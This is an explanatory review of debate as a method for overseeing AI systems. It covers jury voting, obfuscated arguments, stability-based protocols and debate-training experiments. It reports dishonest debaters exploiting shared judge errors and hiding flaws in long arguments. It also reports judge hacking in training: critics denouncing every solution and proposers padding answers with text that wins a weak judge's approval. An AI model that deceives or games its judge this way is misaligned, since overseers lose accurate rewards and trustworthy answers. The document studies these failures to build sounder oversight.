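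If three judges decide independently and each is right 60% of the time, all three are right with probability 0.6³ = 0.216, and exactly two are right with probability 3 × 0.6² × 0.4 = 0.432. The majority is therefore right 64.8% of the time. If each judge is right only 40% of the time, the majority is right with probability 0.064 + 0.288, or 35.2% of the time.

| Independent judges | Majority right, if each is right 60% of the time | Majority right, if each is right 40% of the time |
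|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60.0% | 40.0% |
| 3 | 64.8% | 35.2% |
| 5 | 68.3% | 31.7% |
| 7 | 71.0% | 29.0% |

*Who Reviews The Reviewers?* (2022) says the Condorcet jury theorem "rests on a knife's edge", because with enough judges the majority is almost always right if each judge is slightly more accurate than a coin flip, and almost always wrong if each is slightly less accurate.

Average accuracy can hide a mistake that judges share. If each judge is right 70% of the time on four-fifths of questions, and a common misconception cuts that to 20% on the rest, each judge is right 60% of the time overall and a majority of three is still right 64.8% of the time. But on the questions with the misconception, the majority is right only 10% of the time, half as often as a single judge. A dishonest debater would therefore try to steer every debate toward that misconception.

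According to Carro and colleagues, Voudouris, Witte and Akata (2026) similarly argue on theoretical grounds, in *Judge hacking in recursive debate protocols*, that systematic errors by the judge could let a dishonest debater win. A jury might prevent this if its members err in different ways, but enlarging the jury would not remove a bias they all share. Voudouris and colleagues would therefore judge a jury by its performance on the worst claims a debater can reach. Carro and colleagues' debaters argued fixed statements, so they could not search for such claims.

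Carro and colleagues tested juries by sorting 216 of their human judges into 72 groups of three who had read the same debate and taking a majority vote. The groups were right 43.1% of the time before the debate and 62.5% after it. Weighting each vote by the judge's confidence gave 45.8% and 65.3%. Most of the improvement came from the debate. After reading a debate, the 324 individual judges were right 58.6% of the time, and the formula for independent votes predicts 62.8% for majorities of three, close to the groups' 62.5%.

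Shared bias was also a problem. After the debate, groups in which most members held the true general belief were right 83% of the time, while groups in which most held the false one were right 42% of the time, still worse than chance. Discussing the debate for three to ten minutes in groups of two to four did not improve accuracy, which went from 63.0% to 62.2%, but average confidence rose from 66 to 71.

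When copies of Claude Sonnet 4 had to reach a consensus, discussion cut their accuracy from 49% to 44%. Accuracy fell most, from 93% to 82%, in panels where the majority had the true belief. Without the consensus requirement, a lone judge with the right answer gave it up 26% of the time, while a lone judge with the wrong answer gave it up 18% of the time. In panels of seven drawn from several companies' models, discussion raised accuracy from 58% to 64%. This is the best evidence that diversity helps, but those judges also played characters who differed in religion, politics and other traits, so the gain may not come from mixing the models. The researchers did not test voting with mixed panels.

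Models may be too alike for voting to help much. *SLMJURY* (Laddha, Pradhan and Srivastava, 2026) tested 16 small models on marking answers against an answer key. The best was right 89.55% of the time, and three-model juries built from the top five gained only 0.06 points. A majority vote of three independent judges, each 89% accurate, would be right 96.6% of the time, so the judges must have shared nearly all their errors, unless some of the keys were wrong, which would look the same. This agrees with Hossain and colleagues' estimate that three frontier models are worth about 1.4 independent judges. Having the models debate one another's verdicts lowered accuracy in every set-up tried.

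### Arguing around the judge's errors

Another remedy keeps the same judge but changes what counts as a winning argument. In a 2025 analysis for the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), Irving assumes that people answer at most a small share ε of questions wrongly, and that nobody knows which ones. Under the rule mentioned in the previous section, Bob may overturn the judge's answers on up to that share of questions, and Alice's argument must still hold. If her case that a drug works rests on one trial the judge called sound, Bob can defeat it by overturning that one rating. If she has 30 such trials and any ten would be enough, he must overturn 21 ratings.

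How many answers Bob can overturn depends on which questions the share ε refers to. Suppose ε is one in a thousand. If it is a share of a million questions of the kind people ordinarily face, Bob can overturn 1,000 answers. If the debate then depends on 200 strange questions that people seldom meet, he can overturn all of them and Alice can never win. If ε is instead a share of the questions that trained debaters actually ask, Bob can overturn far fewer answers, but someone has to establish that people get 999 in 1,000 of those strange questions right. Irving leaves open which set of questions to use. Developers can at least see what trained debaters ask, whereas they may not know what an ordinary range of questions looks like.

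Bob also has to commit in advance to which answers he would overturn, because otherwise he could pick them to suit the argument, but a full list would be impossibly long. Irving suggests freezing a copy of Bob, called Cliff, before the debate starts and asking it about each question as it comes up. Testing Cliff on a random sample of questions shows whether it overturns too many answers. But Cliff must then have worked out a good strategy for the whole debate before hearing any of it.

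A commenter asked how anyone could measure ε, the margin allowed for human error, when the questions that matter have no answer key. The respondent suggested that, for some questions, a team of experts with plenty of time could check a sample of ordinary verdicts. Otherwise, developers could raise ε until the debates stopped producing useful work and then lower it slightly. The respondent acknowledged that this second method sets the margin by what keeps debates useful, so it may be smaller than safety requires.

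## Can an honest debater always answer a dishonest one?

The case for debate assumes that if one debater defends a false answer, an equally able opponent can show the judge where it goes wrong. In experiments with human debaters in 2020, the opponent often couldn't.

*Debate update* (Barnes and Christiano, 2020) reports experiments in which people debated physics problems in front of judges who could not solve them. Judges had to pass a test of critical reasoning and get at least one easy physics question wrong. At first, dishonest debaters dodged questions and changed what their ambiguous statements meant. The researchers then required each debater to list specific claims, and the debate continued on only one of them. If a statement was ambiguous, a teammate who had read the debate only up to that point explained it, so the debater could not choose a convenient meaning later. These rules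 dealt with evasion, but a dishonest debater could still make a long argument containing a fatal error that neither side could find. Barnes and Christiano called this the obfuscated argument problem and had no solution to it.

### A thousand steps with one mistake

Suppose Alice claims that a new bridge design will survive any storm. Her argument has 1,000 steps, such as "the deck will not resonate at this wind speed", and her conclusion depends on all of them. Each step is plausible and would take an engineer a day to check, but one is false. Bob has seen many similar designs fail, so he is sure the conclusion is wrong, but he can't tell which step is false. Alice wrote the steps in an afternoon, and she can't tell either.

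When Bob disputed Alice's bank balance, he knew the true balance at every point, so he could always choose a half of the transactions that contained an error. Here he has to guess which half contains the false step. He guesses right half the time in each round, so after ten rounds he reaches the false step in about one debate in 1,000. In the others, the judge finds that the disputed step is true and rules for Alice.

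The judge can't just trust Bob's suspicion, because a dishonest Bob could also claim that a sound argument contains a mistake he can't find. Checking a few steps rarely tells the two cases apart. If the judge checks 20 random steps, all of them will be true in the sound argument, and 98% of the time all of them will be true in the flawed one too. The judge would need 500 checks for an even chance of finding the mistake. Barnes and Christiano point out that anyone who can do that much checking doesn't need a debate. The debaters could write out their whole arguments, and a model trained to imitate a human checker could read every step.

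This undermines the premise that a copy of a model can find the falsehoods the model tells. Self-play makes Bob as capable as Alice, but that doesn't help when Alice doesn't know where her own mistake is. Irving and colleagues avoided this problem by assuming that both debaters have unlimited computing power, which would let Bob check everything. The later theorem that a judge only has to read a few bits makes the same assumption.

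### How to build an argument nobody can fault

Alice can produce such an argument without knowing much about the subject. Suppose she has to defend a false conclusion F. She picks a statement A that has an even chance of being true, and claims both that A is true and that if A is true, so is F. Exactly one of these claims is false, but nobody can tell which without settling A. She then splits each claim in the same way, using other uncertain statements, and gets four claims, one of them false. After ten rounds she has 1,024 claims, only one of them false. To find it, Bob has to settle a chain of ten questions that she chose because they are hard.

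The physics debaters used a looser version. They looked for a claim that would probably be true if their answer was right, would be true about half the time if their answer was wrong, and sounded like something an honest debater would say. After repeating this enough times, they were either defending something true or had collected enough false assumptions to support their answer.

Prime numbers give another example of how debaters can know that an argument contains an error without being able to find it. A quick test can show that a 600-digit number is not prime without finding its factors, and nobody knows a fast way to find them on an ordinary computer. Suppose Alice claims that such a number is prime, divides the smaller numbers into ranges and says that no range contains a factor. Both debaters can run the test and see that she is wrong, but Bob doesn't know which range to dispute. Barnes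 and Christiano think a judge could learn to distrust this particular argument, since searching for factors is obviously harder than running the test.

The physics arguments gave the judge no such clue, because the honest ones were long and fragile too. Barnes and Christiano examined two honest arguments in which the debaters had already written out around 30 steps each, less than half the total. The judge often had to be at least 99% sure of a step to favour the honest side on it. An expert may have good reason to be 90% confident in an answer, but that confidence often rests on concepts and instincts built up over years. An argument that a layperson can follow can't rely on these, so it is much longer and doesn't resemble the expert's own reasoning.

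One commenter suggested letting Bob argue that Alice's whole approach is suspicious. Barnes agreed that this was the obvious next step but doubted it would work. Bob's reason may be that he has solved many physics problems and this approach feels messy, which is hard to prove to someone without that experience.

Barnes and Christiano concluded that people can trust an argument only if it is small enough to search for a flaw, or robust enough that its conclusion stays true unless many of its steps are false. Later theorists have tried to build a protocol on each condition.

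### Writing the whole argument out

The 2023 protocol by Brown-Cohen and colleagues, in which the judge checks only the step of Alice's written working that Bob disputes, relies on the argument being small enough for Bob to search. In the bridge example, Alice has to write out the day's work behind her claim that the deck will not resonate, and behind each of the other 999 claims, down to steps that a person could judge. Bob can then go through the steps one at a time and predict what a person would say about each.

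The theorem covers problems whose solution a person could check with enough time. If the computation takes *T* steps, the honest debater needs about *T* log *T* steps to win. When *T* is a million, log *T* is about 20.

The version in which Alice states probabilities also works when human judges disagree. Suppose she leaves a study out of the review of research on caffeine and says that 75% of people would call the study flawed. If Bob objects, the judge polls people, and Alice wins if the share is close to 75%. Small errors in many such estimates could add up, so the theorem limits how much the result may depend on them. If shifting every estimate by up to one percentage point can shift the final probability by at most *K* points, the number of human answers needed grows with *K*² but not with the length of the working. With *K* equal to 1, the constants in the published protocol give roughly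 ten million answers about the disputed step, though the constants in a proof are often far larger than practice requires.

The protocol fails when the full argument is too long to write. Suppose a model solves a problem in 10,000 of its own steps, each of which would take 10,000 steps to explain to a person. The full argument has 100 million steps. Alice could write only her own 10,000 steps and then explain one that Bob picks, for a total of 20,000. But Bob would have to know which step is wrong before she explains it, and she can hide the error from him as before.

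*Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* describes an attempt to repair this shortened debate by testing whether Alice can answer the kind of question she claims to answer. In the prime-number case, Bob multiplies two primes of his own and asks a fresh copy of Alice about the factors of the result. If the copy claims there are none in a range where Bob knows there is one, he has caught it lying. This works only if Bob can make up questions whose answers he secretly knows and that Alice can't tell from the real ones. For some problems, he can't do this without solving the problem himself. A commenter also noticed that the copy could say it doesn't know, which would prove nothing about Alice's original claims unless someone could show that the two problems are equally hard.

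### Putting odds on the parts

*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* keeps the short, branching debate, but Bob only has to estimate how likely each part of Alice's argument is to be true, rather than find the error. Alice, the prover, decides what to debate next.

1. Alice answers a yes-or-no question, and Bob, the estimator, gives a probability that the answer is yes.
2. Alice bets that his probability is too high, too low or about right. She also breaks the claim into a few subclaims, using an agreed rule for deciding the claim from their truth or falsehood.
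3. Bob gives probabilities for the subclaims. A random draw from these, put through the agreed rule, shows on average what they imply about the claim. If they imply a different figure from the one he gave before, Alice gains in proportion to the difference if she bet in the right direction and loses if she bet in the wrong one.
4. Alice chooses one subclaim, and the two of them repeat the second and third steps on it.
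5. In the last round, a human judge decides whether the remaining claim is true, and this settles Alice's final bet.

Bob loses whatever Alice gains. The stakes rise in each round, so the human verdict counts most. Alice also gets a small reward at the start, based on how closely her answer matches Bob's first estimate.

Suppose Alice splits a false claim into ten subclaims that must all be true for the claim to hold. Exactly one is false, but neither she nor Bob knows which. Bob gives the claim a probability of zero and each subclaim 90%, and adds that exactly one subclaim is false. Alice picks a subclaim to continue with. If she bets that 90% is too low, she gains 0.1 in the nine cases out of ten where the subclaim is true and loses 0.9 in the tenth. If she bets that it is too high, she loses 0.1 nine times and gains 0.9 once. Either bet averages zero because she doesn't know which subclaim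 is false, the same ignorance that used to protect her.

The theorem shows that if Alice lies, Bob can choose probabilities that she cannot, on average, tell from the truth, using only moderately more computing power than she has. She then earns little beyond the reward for the questions she answers correctly. It also guarantees an honest Alice a minimum reward whatever Bob does, provided she can answer every subclaim and her argument is stable, a condition explained below. So if Bob always adapts to Alice, her best policy is to answer nearly every question correctly.

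Some of the assumptions are demanding. Bob has to consider every combination of true and false subclaims. With *q* subclaims, this multiplies his work by 2 to the power 3*q*, which is about 4,000 for four subclaims and over a billion for ten. The proof also constructs Bob's strategy with a procedure that requires the right answers, so it shows that a good Bob exists but not how to build one. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* suggests training Bob several times for each update to Alice, so that she always faces an opponent who has adapted to her.

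The two debaters must also know roughly the same things. When a commenter asked what would happen if Alice knew where the flaw was and Bob didn't, Irving replied that a stronger or very different Alice could steer the debate through arguments that Bob couldn't answer.

### Why the argument has to be stable

An argument is stable if small doubts about its parts cause only small doubts about its conclusion. To make this exact, start with the true answers to all the subclaims and reverse some of them at random, in any pattern, so that each has a probability of at most ε of being reversed. The argument is ρ-stable if, for every ε,

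$$P(\text{the conclusion changes}) \le \rho\,\varepsilon$$

The smallest ρ that satisfies this measures how fragile the argument is. Suppose 20 of 30 drug trials favour the drug and the agreed rule is that a majority decides. Five of the 20 would have to be unsound to overturn the conclusion. If somebody reverses five of the 20 at random, each of the 20 changes with probability 1/4 and the conclusion always changes, so ρ is 4.

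| Argument, with all its claims true | Parts that must fail to overturn it | ρ |
|---|---|---|
| 20 of 30 trials favour the drug, and a majority decides | 5 of the 20 | 4 |
| Ten steps, all of them needed | 1 of the 10 | 10 |
| 50 of 99 papers support a claim, and a majority decides | 1 of the 50 | 50 |
| 1,000 steps, all of them needed | 1 of the 1,000 | 1,000 |

To see why the protocol excludes fragile arguments, suppose Alice is honest and all ten steps of her argument are true. Bob wrongly says that the conclusion is certainly false, then gives each step a 90% chance of being true and says that exactly one is false. These probabilities are consistent with his first estimate, so Alice gains nothing by betting that he contradicted himself. She can have the judge confirm any step, but Bob's probability for it was only 0.1 too low, so she gains 0.1 before stakes are applied, or 0.001 if the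 argument has 1,000 steps.

If Alice has 20 favourable trials out of 30, Bob has to doubt at least one of them more strongly. To say consistently that the conclusion is certainly false, he must say that at least five of the 20 trials are unsound, so he has to give at least one of them a 75% chance or less of being sound. Alice picks that trial, the judge confirms that it is sound, and she gains at least 0.25.

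Bob gave the ten true steps exactly the estimates an honest Bob would give if one step were false and nobody knew which. The protocol can't reward Alice in one case without rewarding her in the other, so it rejects her argument in both. An unstable argument therefore makes the protocol less useful but not less safe, since a dishonest Alice still loses on average but an honest one may be unable to prove something she knows.

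Theorists have already corrected the definition once. The first version, in 2025, measured Bob's error on each subclaim given the truth of the earlier ones, which left a mistake in the proof of the main theorem. Three researchers who are now among the paper's authors found the mistake and fixed it by using the overall probability of each subclaim instead. *Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen and Irving, 2025), which announced the first version, also reported a theorem that enough independent evidence guarantees a stable argument. The corrected paper of July 2026 does not include that theorem and leaves open how often stable arguments exist.

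### Choosing a part at random

In 2026, Li and colleagues published a simpler protocol for the same class of arguments. Bob only has to see how the parts of the argument fit together, and no longer has to estimate anything about the subject.

1. Alice states her answer, breaks it into subclaims and says which are true. Under the agreed rule, these must imply her answer.
2. Bob calculates how sensitive the conclusion is to the subclaims. If the figure is above a limit fixed beforehand, Alice loses at once.
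3. Otherwise, Bob picks a subclaim at random, favouring those on which the conclusion depends most, and Alice has to break that one down in the same way.
4. After a set number of rounds, a human judge answers the remaining claim, and Alice wins if her answer matches.

The measure of sensitivity is fractional block sensitivity, which comes from the study of how many questions a calculation must ask. Call a group of subclaims critical if reversing all of them would change the conclusion. Bob gives each subclaim a weight of zero or more so that every critical group has a total weight of at least 1, and he makes the sum of all the weights as small as possible. That sum is the fractional block sensitivity:

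$$\text{fbs} = \min \sum_i t_i \quad \text{such that} \quad \sum_{i \in B} t_i \ge 1 \ \text{for every critical group } B$$

For the 20 favourable trials, every critical group contains at least five of them, so Bob gives each trial a weight of 1/5 and the sum is 4. For 1,000 steps that are all needed, each step is a critical group by itself and needs a weight of 1, so the sum is 1,000. These are the same values as ρ, because an argument is ρ-stable exactly when its fractional block sensitivity is at most ρ.

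Bob can also use the weights to choose which subclaim to check. If Alice's conclusion is false, her false subclaims must form a critical group. Bob picks a subclaim with probability proportional to its weight, so he picks a false one with probability at least 1/ρ. If Alice lies about the drug trials, at least five of the 20 she calls favourable are not, so a random pick finds one of those five or more at least a quarter of the time.

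With *d* rounds, Bob's chance of ending on a false claim is at least 1 in ρ^*d*, or 1 in 64 for three rounds with a ρ of 4. Alice never loses when she is honest, so a single loss shows that her answer is false. At those odds, about 190 debates would catch a false answer with 95% probability. By comparison, the full argument has 27,000 final claims if every claim has 30 parts.

This protocol has stronger guarantees than the prover-estimator version. Honesty is each debater's best strategy whatever the other does, and the guarantee holds for every question. In the prover-estimator version, Bob's best strategy depends on Alice's, and the guarantee holds only on average over many questions. Li and colleagues expect the stronger guarantees to make training easier and more stable.

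### What "optimal" means here

Li and colleagues call the protocol instance-optimal because, for any argument, no protocol can find a flaw with substantially fewer questions about what the human judge would say. Their bound applies to each argument separately, according to its sensitivity, whereas a worst-case bound would show only that some arguments need this many questions. To be right 95% of the time on the three-round argument, a checker needs at least 58 questions, even if it can see the complete argument and an honest Bob helps. For the 1,000-step argument about the bridge, it needs at least 900.

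The proof uses the difficulty that Barnes and Christiano described. No matter how a checker distributes its questions, it will probably miss some critical group of claims. If those claims were false, the checker would see the same thing as it would for a sound argument, unless it happened to ask about one of them.

The count includes questions that Bob answers for himself by predicting the judge, so it doesn't contradict the 2023 protocol, in which the human may check only one step but Bob has to go through them all. The bound also depends on the argument, so Alice can lower it by finding a more stable argument for the same answer.

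The bound treats human judgment as a black box, meaning that the only way to learn the judge's answer to a question is to ask that question or predict the answer. But a person's answers follow patterns. Someone who rejects one trial because it had no control group will probably reject others for the same reason. Li and colleagues conclude that better protocols must use some structure of this kind, though they doubt that anyone could describe human judgment as completely as the classic single-prover proofs require.

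Stability also reduces the need for an opponent. Chen, Kalai and Xi (2026), in *How to Avoid Debate*, object that debate requires two models of equal ability, one of them truthful. They use a single prover and a checker who spot-checks the human answers that the argument relies on. Other tests confirm that the conclusion follows from those answers. Their method works if the conclusion would survive changes to a small share of the answers. If that share is 1%, the version with the fewest checks examines on the order of 100 answers, but it is secure only against provers with limited computing power. All the versions for human judgment need the argument's structure fixed beforehand, whereas Li and colleagues let Alice devise it during the debate.

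This narrows debate's theoretical advantage, which came from single-prover proofs failing when steps depend on human judgment. Barbara, Chiesa and Guan proved in 2025 that such proofs still fail for unstable arguments. But the protocols by Li and colleagues and in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* can't verify those arguments either. Only the 2023 protocol can, and only if Alice can write them out in full.

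Chen and colleagues suggest making a task more robust by asking several people each question and taking the majority answer. That protects against careless judges, but it doesn't solve the problem with the bridge argument. If five people judge each of the 1,000 steps, changing three of the 5,000 answers is still enough to overturn the conclusion, provided all three are on the same step.

### Do real questions have stable arguments?

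UK AISI's *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* lists a solution to obfuscated arguments among the things developers would need before relying on debate. The protocols provide one for stable arguments, so how fully they meet this need depends largely on how common such arguments are.

*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* gives reasons for optimism about science and law, where people weigh many uncertain pieces of evidence. A conclusion that depends on 50 delicate judgments all being right is suspect. Mathematical proofs do depend on every step, but a computer can check them, so Alice could prove the mathematical parts in the proof-checking language Lean and debate only the rest. This wouldn't cover cases where every part matters and no computer can check them, such as a contract in which one badly worded clause is enough to cause harm.

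In a reply to Brown-Cohen and Irving, Barnes praised the technical work but did not think it should much change anyone's view of whether obfuscated arguments are a problem. The stability condition excludes any argument in which errors accumulate, and in her view the protocol does not solve the original physics examples. It was always possible to be safe by ignoring every argument that might be obfuscated, but the hard part was accepting the honest ones among them.

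She also argued that the 2020 results may be too pessimistic, because the honest debaters may have used poor tactics. They could have looked for several independent lines of evidence. An engineer who thinks the bridge is safe might cite a wind-tunnel test, the record of similar bridges and a separate simulation, and argue that any two of these are enough. At that level, ρ is 1.5 rather than 1,000. Each line of evidence would still have to break down into stable parts, all the way to claims that the judge can decide.

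There may be no such argument for some knowledge. Barnes mentions Christiano's example of a model that learns to translate a language without seeing any translations. Its translations might be reliably correct, but they would be based on faint patterns across an enormous amount of text. Neither a short list of steps nor a handful of independent facts would show a judge why a particular translation is correct.

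The experiments on judges' accuracy don't settle how often this happens. In most of them, the honest side could win by citing a passage from a story or an input that broke a program, so a flaw was easy to point to once someone had found it. Irving said in 2025 that experiments since 2020 had been too small in various ways to detect obfuscated arguments. He wants more debates between people, and question sets designed to elicit such arguments. Barnes wants well-trained judges who engage deeply with each case, and wants experiments to require very high reliability rather than a statistically significant gain over a baseline.

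Jacob Pfau, who worked with Irving at the AI Security Institute, suggested asking whether a textbook uses one particular theorem to prove another. The debaters can see the proof and the judge can't. A dishonest debater could describe a different proof that is also correct, so the honest one would have to argue about which proof is more natural or more standard. It is unclear what independent evidence could support either claim, so this is a good place to look for true answers that lack stable arguments.

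Researchers could also measure stability directly by having experts break down conclusions they already know to be true, as a debate would, and count how many parts would have to fail at each level to overturn the claim above. To test for obfuscation, researchers could train a model to defend false conclusions with long arguments and have a copy of it look for the flaw. If the copy did no better than choosing steps at random, obfuscation would be a practical problem for that model, and its developers could trust only arguments that passed a stability check or that someone had read in full.

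## What happens when debaters are trained to win?

Most of the debaters so far were off-the-shelf models prompted to argue. Irving and colleagues intended debate to provide rewards for training. During such training, the judge also has to handle arguments that a model has learned to tailor to it.

Training reinforces whatever the judge approves, so a judging error too rare to matter in tests with untrained models can come to decide most verdicts. Supporters of debate hope that an opponent trained alongside the model will learn to expose the error as fast as the model learns to exploit it.

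The early training studies measured whether the judge reached the right verdict more often. The main studies from 2026 measure whether the model itself gives more right answers, because a developer would run debates only during training and then use the model's first answer. The two measures can give different results, because a judge that rejects most correct solutions can still help the model improve if it rejects wrong ones even more often.

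### Early attempts, on stories the judge could not read

Radhakrishnan (2023), in *Anthropic Fall 2023 Debate Progress Update*, trained debaters built on Claude 2 with a two-answer version of QuALITY, the questions about stories used in the early experiments. Each debater read the story and wrote one opening argument without seeing its opponent's, because earlier models at Anthropic had failed to engage with each other's arguments. The judge saw the arguments, with genuine quotations marked, but not the story. The winning argument received a reward that grew with the judge's preference for it, and the losing argument received an equal penalty. Meanwhile, Radhakrishnan trained the judge on the right answers.

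Later debaters beat earlier ones, and the judge's accuracy on 500 new questions rose from 73.1% to 77.7%. A judge trained on the same questions without seeing any arguments stayed at about 67%. But the gain seems to have come from training the judge, since judges were not clearly more accurate with stronger debaters than with weaker ones. This result doesn't clearly support the boldest prediction of debate's supporters, that stronger debaters should make judges more accurate.

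In *Training Language Models to Win Debates With Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy*, Arnesen, Rein and Michael (2024) kept the judge fixed while they trained the debaters, and found a small effect in the predicted direction. The judge was GPT-4 Turbo, which they had first trained on human verdicts from earlier debate experiments. They did this because the original version sided with a lone consultant 72% of the time, although the consultant was right only half the time. The debaters were copies of Llama 3 8B, a much smaller model, so the judge's main handicap was that it couldn't read the story.

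At each turn, a debater in training wrote two versions of its speech, and the debate continued from both. The researchers used the judge's final confidence to decide which version had worked better, then trained the model to favour it. The fully trained debater won 82.5% of its debates against the version it started from, and the judge's accuracy on 433 questions rose by 4 percentage points. Training consultants in the same way raised how often the judge sided with them from 36% to 50%, but did not make the judge more accurate.

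Trained debaters quoted nearly twice as many words from the story as untrained ones. Trained consultants seemed to quote less than untrained ones, and 98% of what they quoted in their second speech repeated their first. Arnesen and colleagues also had GPT-4o, which was not used in training, judge the speeches. The correlation between win rates with GPT-4o and with the training judge was 0.98 for debaters but only 0.51 for consultants. Part of what the consultants learned therefore worked mainly on the judge they had trained with, a mild form of judge hacking.

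Rebuttal accounted for little of debate's advantage. Averaged over training, the judge was right 77% of the time after a debate, 75% after reading two consultants who hadn't seen each other's arguments, and 68% after one consultant. One-round debates were as useful as two-round debates. The debaters may have been too weak to rebut anything. In one published transcript, a fully trained debater repeats the same few words dozens of times.

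Both studies assigned each debater an answer, so neither could show whether training improves the answers a model chooses for itself.

### Picking the best of many drafts

Reinforcement learning on strong models is expensive, and a run may fail more because of its settings than because of debate. In *Debate with self-play best-of-n optimization*, Gould, Martin and colleagues (2026) at the research group Arcadia Alignment looked for a cheaper substitute. For each question, Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote 50 solutions, 50 critiques of each solution and 20 rebuttals to each critique. After reading each exchange, a weaker model judged how likely the solution was to be right.

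To imitate a trained proposer, the researchers draw several of the 50 solutions and keep the one with the best score. To imitate a trained critic, they draw several critiques and keep the one that lowers the score most. Suppose the judge, reading solutions alone, gives solution A a 90% chance of being right and solution B 70%. After the judge reads these critiques, the chances fall to 20% and 60%. Rewarding the judge's initial scores would favour A, whereas debate would favour B. The researchers then check whether the favoured solution is right.

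The experiments used 28 programming problems, visual puzzles and formal proofs, all of which the model solved only some of the time. On the programming problems, selecting harder for the judge's approval without a critic made solutions more likely to be approved but less likely to be correct. On the puzzles, the same selection raised accuracy by about 20 points, so selecting for a weak judge's approval doesn't always reduce accuracy. With a critic, accuracy on the programming problems and proofs rose while the approval rate fell. Adding a rebuttal helped on programming and puzzles but reduced accuracy on the proofs, where giving the proposer extra thinking time helped more than a debate.

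Using the best of ten draft critiques instead of an ordinary one made no measurable difference overall. Selection did help on five of the ten programming problems, because the selected critiques more often found an input on which the program failed. On another problem, no critique found such an input, and selecting the most damaging one made the results worse. A follow-up comment on the study suggests that the additional critiques helped mostly by providing a larger sample. Averaging the judge's score over many ordinary critiques produced a large gain, and picking the harshest one added little, except in programming debates with a rebuttal.

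If that holds in real training, debate needs a critic, but the critic doesn't have to be trained to win, which would remove much of the case for self-play. The substitute can't settle this because it selects solutions one question at a time, so it can't reproduce a trick that a trained model learns on some questions and uses on all of them. The critics also had no private reasoning and often raised several false complaints before a real one, which made the judge suspicious of the real one too. In preliminary runs, Kenton and colleagues (2026) did train a proposer against a fixed critic, and the proposer did no better than one with no critic.

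### A critic that condemned every answer

In *RL on debate games shows proposal accuracy uplift alongside judge hacking*, Wells, Velja and colleagues (2026) used full reinforcement learning on debates about the harder questions in MATH, a standard set of competition problems. Qwen3-30B played both proposer and critic. The judge was the much smaller Llama 3.1 8B in one set of runs and Qwen3-30B itself in another. In the short version of the debate, the judge ruled after a single critique. In the long version, the proposer replied to the critique and the critic spoke again before the judge ruled.

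They had also considered debates between two rival answers. But two copies of a model that are free to choose their answers often give essentially the same one, and then either agree or argue about trivial details.

With the small judge, proposers trained by either kind of debate were more accurate than those trained by consultancy, but less accurate than those rewarded for matching the true answers. With the Qwen judge, the methods produced proposers of similar accuracy, because that judge could tell right solutions from wrong ones almost perfectly from the start.

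The proposers improved while the judge got worse. In the long debates with the small judge, its verdicts matched the truth much less often after the first 50 training steps, mainly because it rejected more and more correct solutions. The critic had learned to denounce every solution in strong language, correct or not. In the long debates, it also learned to save its attack for the last speech, which the proposer couldn't answer. The Qwen judge got worse in the same way, but more slowly.

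A proposer can still learn from such a judge because training compares several attempts at the same problem and reinforces those that do better than average. If the judge accepts 10% of correct solutions and 2% of wrong ones, a correct solution will usually lose, but its average reward is five times that of a wrong one. This works as long as the judge has some ability to tell correct solutions from wrong ones, but the rules don't ensure that it will.

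Wells and colleagues blame the rules more than the models. The critic always gains when the judge rejects a solution, faces no penalty for a false accusation, and speaks last. They suggest penalising critiques that the proposer can show to be spurious, or having both sides write their closing statements at the same time. They don't know whether these changes would make the game robust or only make its failures subtler. They ran each setting once, and they put more work into the debate prompts than into the consultancy prompts, which may have favoured debate.

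### Debate against plain RLAIF

The fullest comparison is by Kenton and colleagues (2026) at Google DeepMind. They trained a model of the Gemini 2.5 Flash class on problems similar to those in the American Invitational Mathematics Examination, a hard contest for school students. The judge was a smaller model, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, which they kept fixed during training. On its own, the judge solved about 67% of the test problems, slightly more than the model in training did at first.

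The same model played both proposer and critic, and the two roles split the reward according to the judge's eight verdicts. At each step, the software chose one turn of the debate at random, sampled several versions of that turn, continued the debate from each one to a verdict, and reinforced the versions that did well. About half the training therefore went into writing solutions and half into writing critiques. Critiques that exceeded a word limit incurred a penalty. The model never trained on the right answers, which the researchers used only to measure the results.

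They compared debate with plain RLAIF, which used the same judge but no critic, and with training that rewarded the model for matching the true answers. The second comparison gave an estimate of the best that any judge could achieve.

Under RLAIF, the judge's approval kept rising while accuracy rose and then fell. The judge's MCC, a measure of how well its verdicts track the truth, declined steadily. The model had learned to add text that won the judge's approval but was unrelated to the mathematics. One such addition appeared in about 90% of its solutions 30% of the way through training, and in almost all of them by 60%. The judge's written assessments shrank from about 3,000 words to 500 and became more superficial. Since the judge was frozen, this change must have come from the solutions it was reading.

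With a critic, approval rose less, the MCC stayed stable for much longer, and accuracy reached a higher level and remained there.

| Source of reward | Peak accuracy on new problems | Gain over RLAIF |
|---|---|---|
| RLAIF, no critic | 72.6% | – |
| Debate | 74.7% | 2.1 points |
| True answers | 77.3% | 4.7 points |

From the unrounded figures, the share of the possible gain that debate achieved is

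$$\frac{74.74 - 72.63}{77.30 - 72.63} = \frac{2.11}{4.67} \approx 0.45$$

On 1,000 new problems, a model trained with debate would solve about 21 more than one trained with RLAIF, and a model trained on the true answers would solve about 47 more. Kenton and colleagues report this as a "45% performance gap recovered", because 21 is about 45% of 47.

Comparing peaks makes RLAIF look better than it would be in practice. To stop training at the peak, a developer has to measure the model's accuracy, which requires the right answers, and a developer who has those doesn't need a judge. Without them, the developer sees only rising approval and keeps training past the peak, as accuracy declines. With debate, it matters much less when training stops, and Kenton and colleagues consider this more important than the two extra points.

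They also ran an experiment that suggests why judge hacking spreads so quickly. They trained models on only a fifth of the problems. A model rewarded for true answers did much better on the problems it had practised than on new ones, while a model rewarded by the judge impressed the judge nearly as much on new problems as on old ones. Kenton and colleagues suggest that persuasion generalised more easily than mathematics because a judge's weakness is much the same on every question, whereas a mathematical skill helps with only some. If so, a model could learn a trick from a few questions on which the judge is easy to fool, then use it everywhere.

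The critic made some useful points, such as noting steps that the proposer had skipped or not justified. It also quibbled over the wording of problems, but these quibbles seldom won a majority of the judge's votes. Early in training it often conceded that a solution was right, but by the end it rarely did. The default instructions told it to confirm correct solutions, but critics given those instructions ended up behaving like critics told to argue against every solution. The team accepts this because they plan to use only the proposer's first answer, and they would count a debate with a lying critic as a success if the debate made that answer correct.

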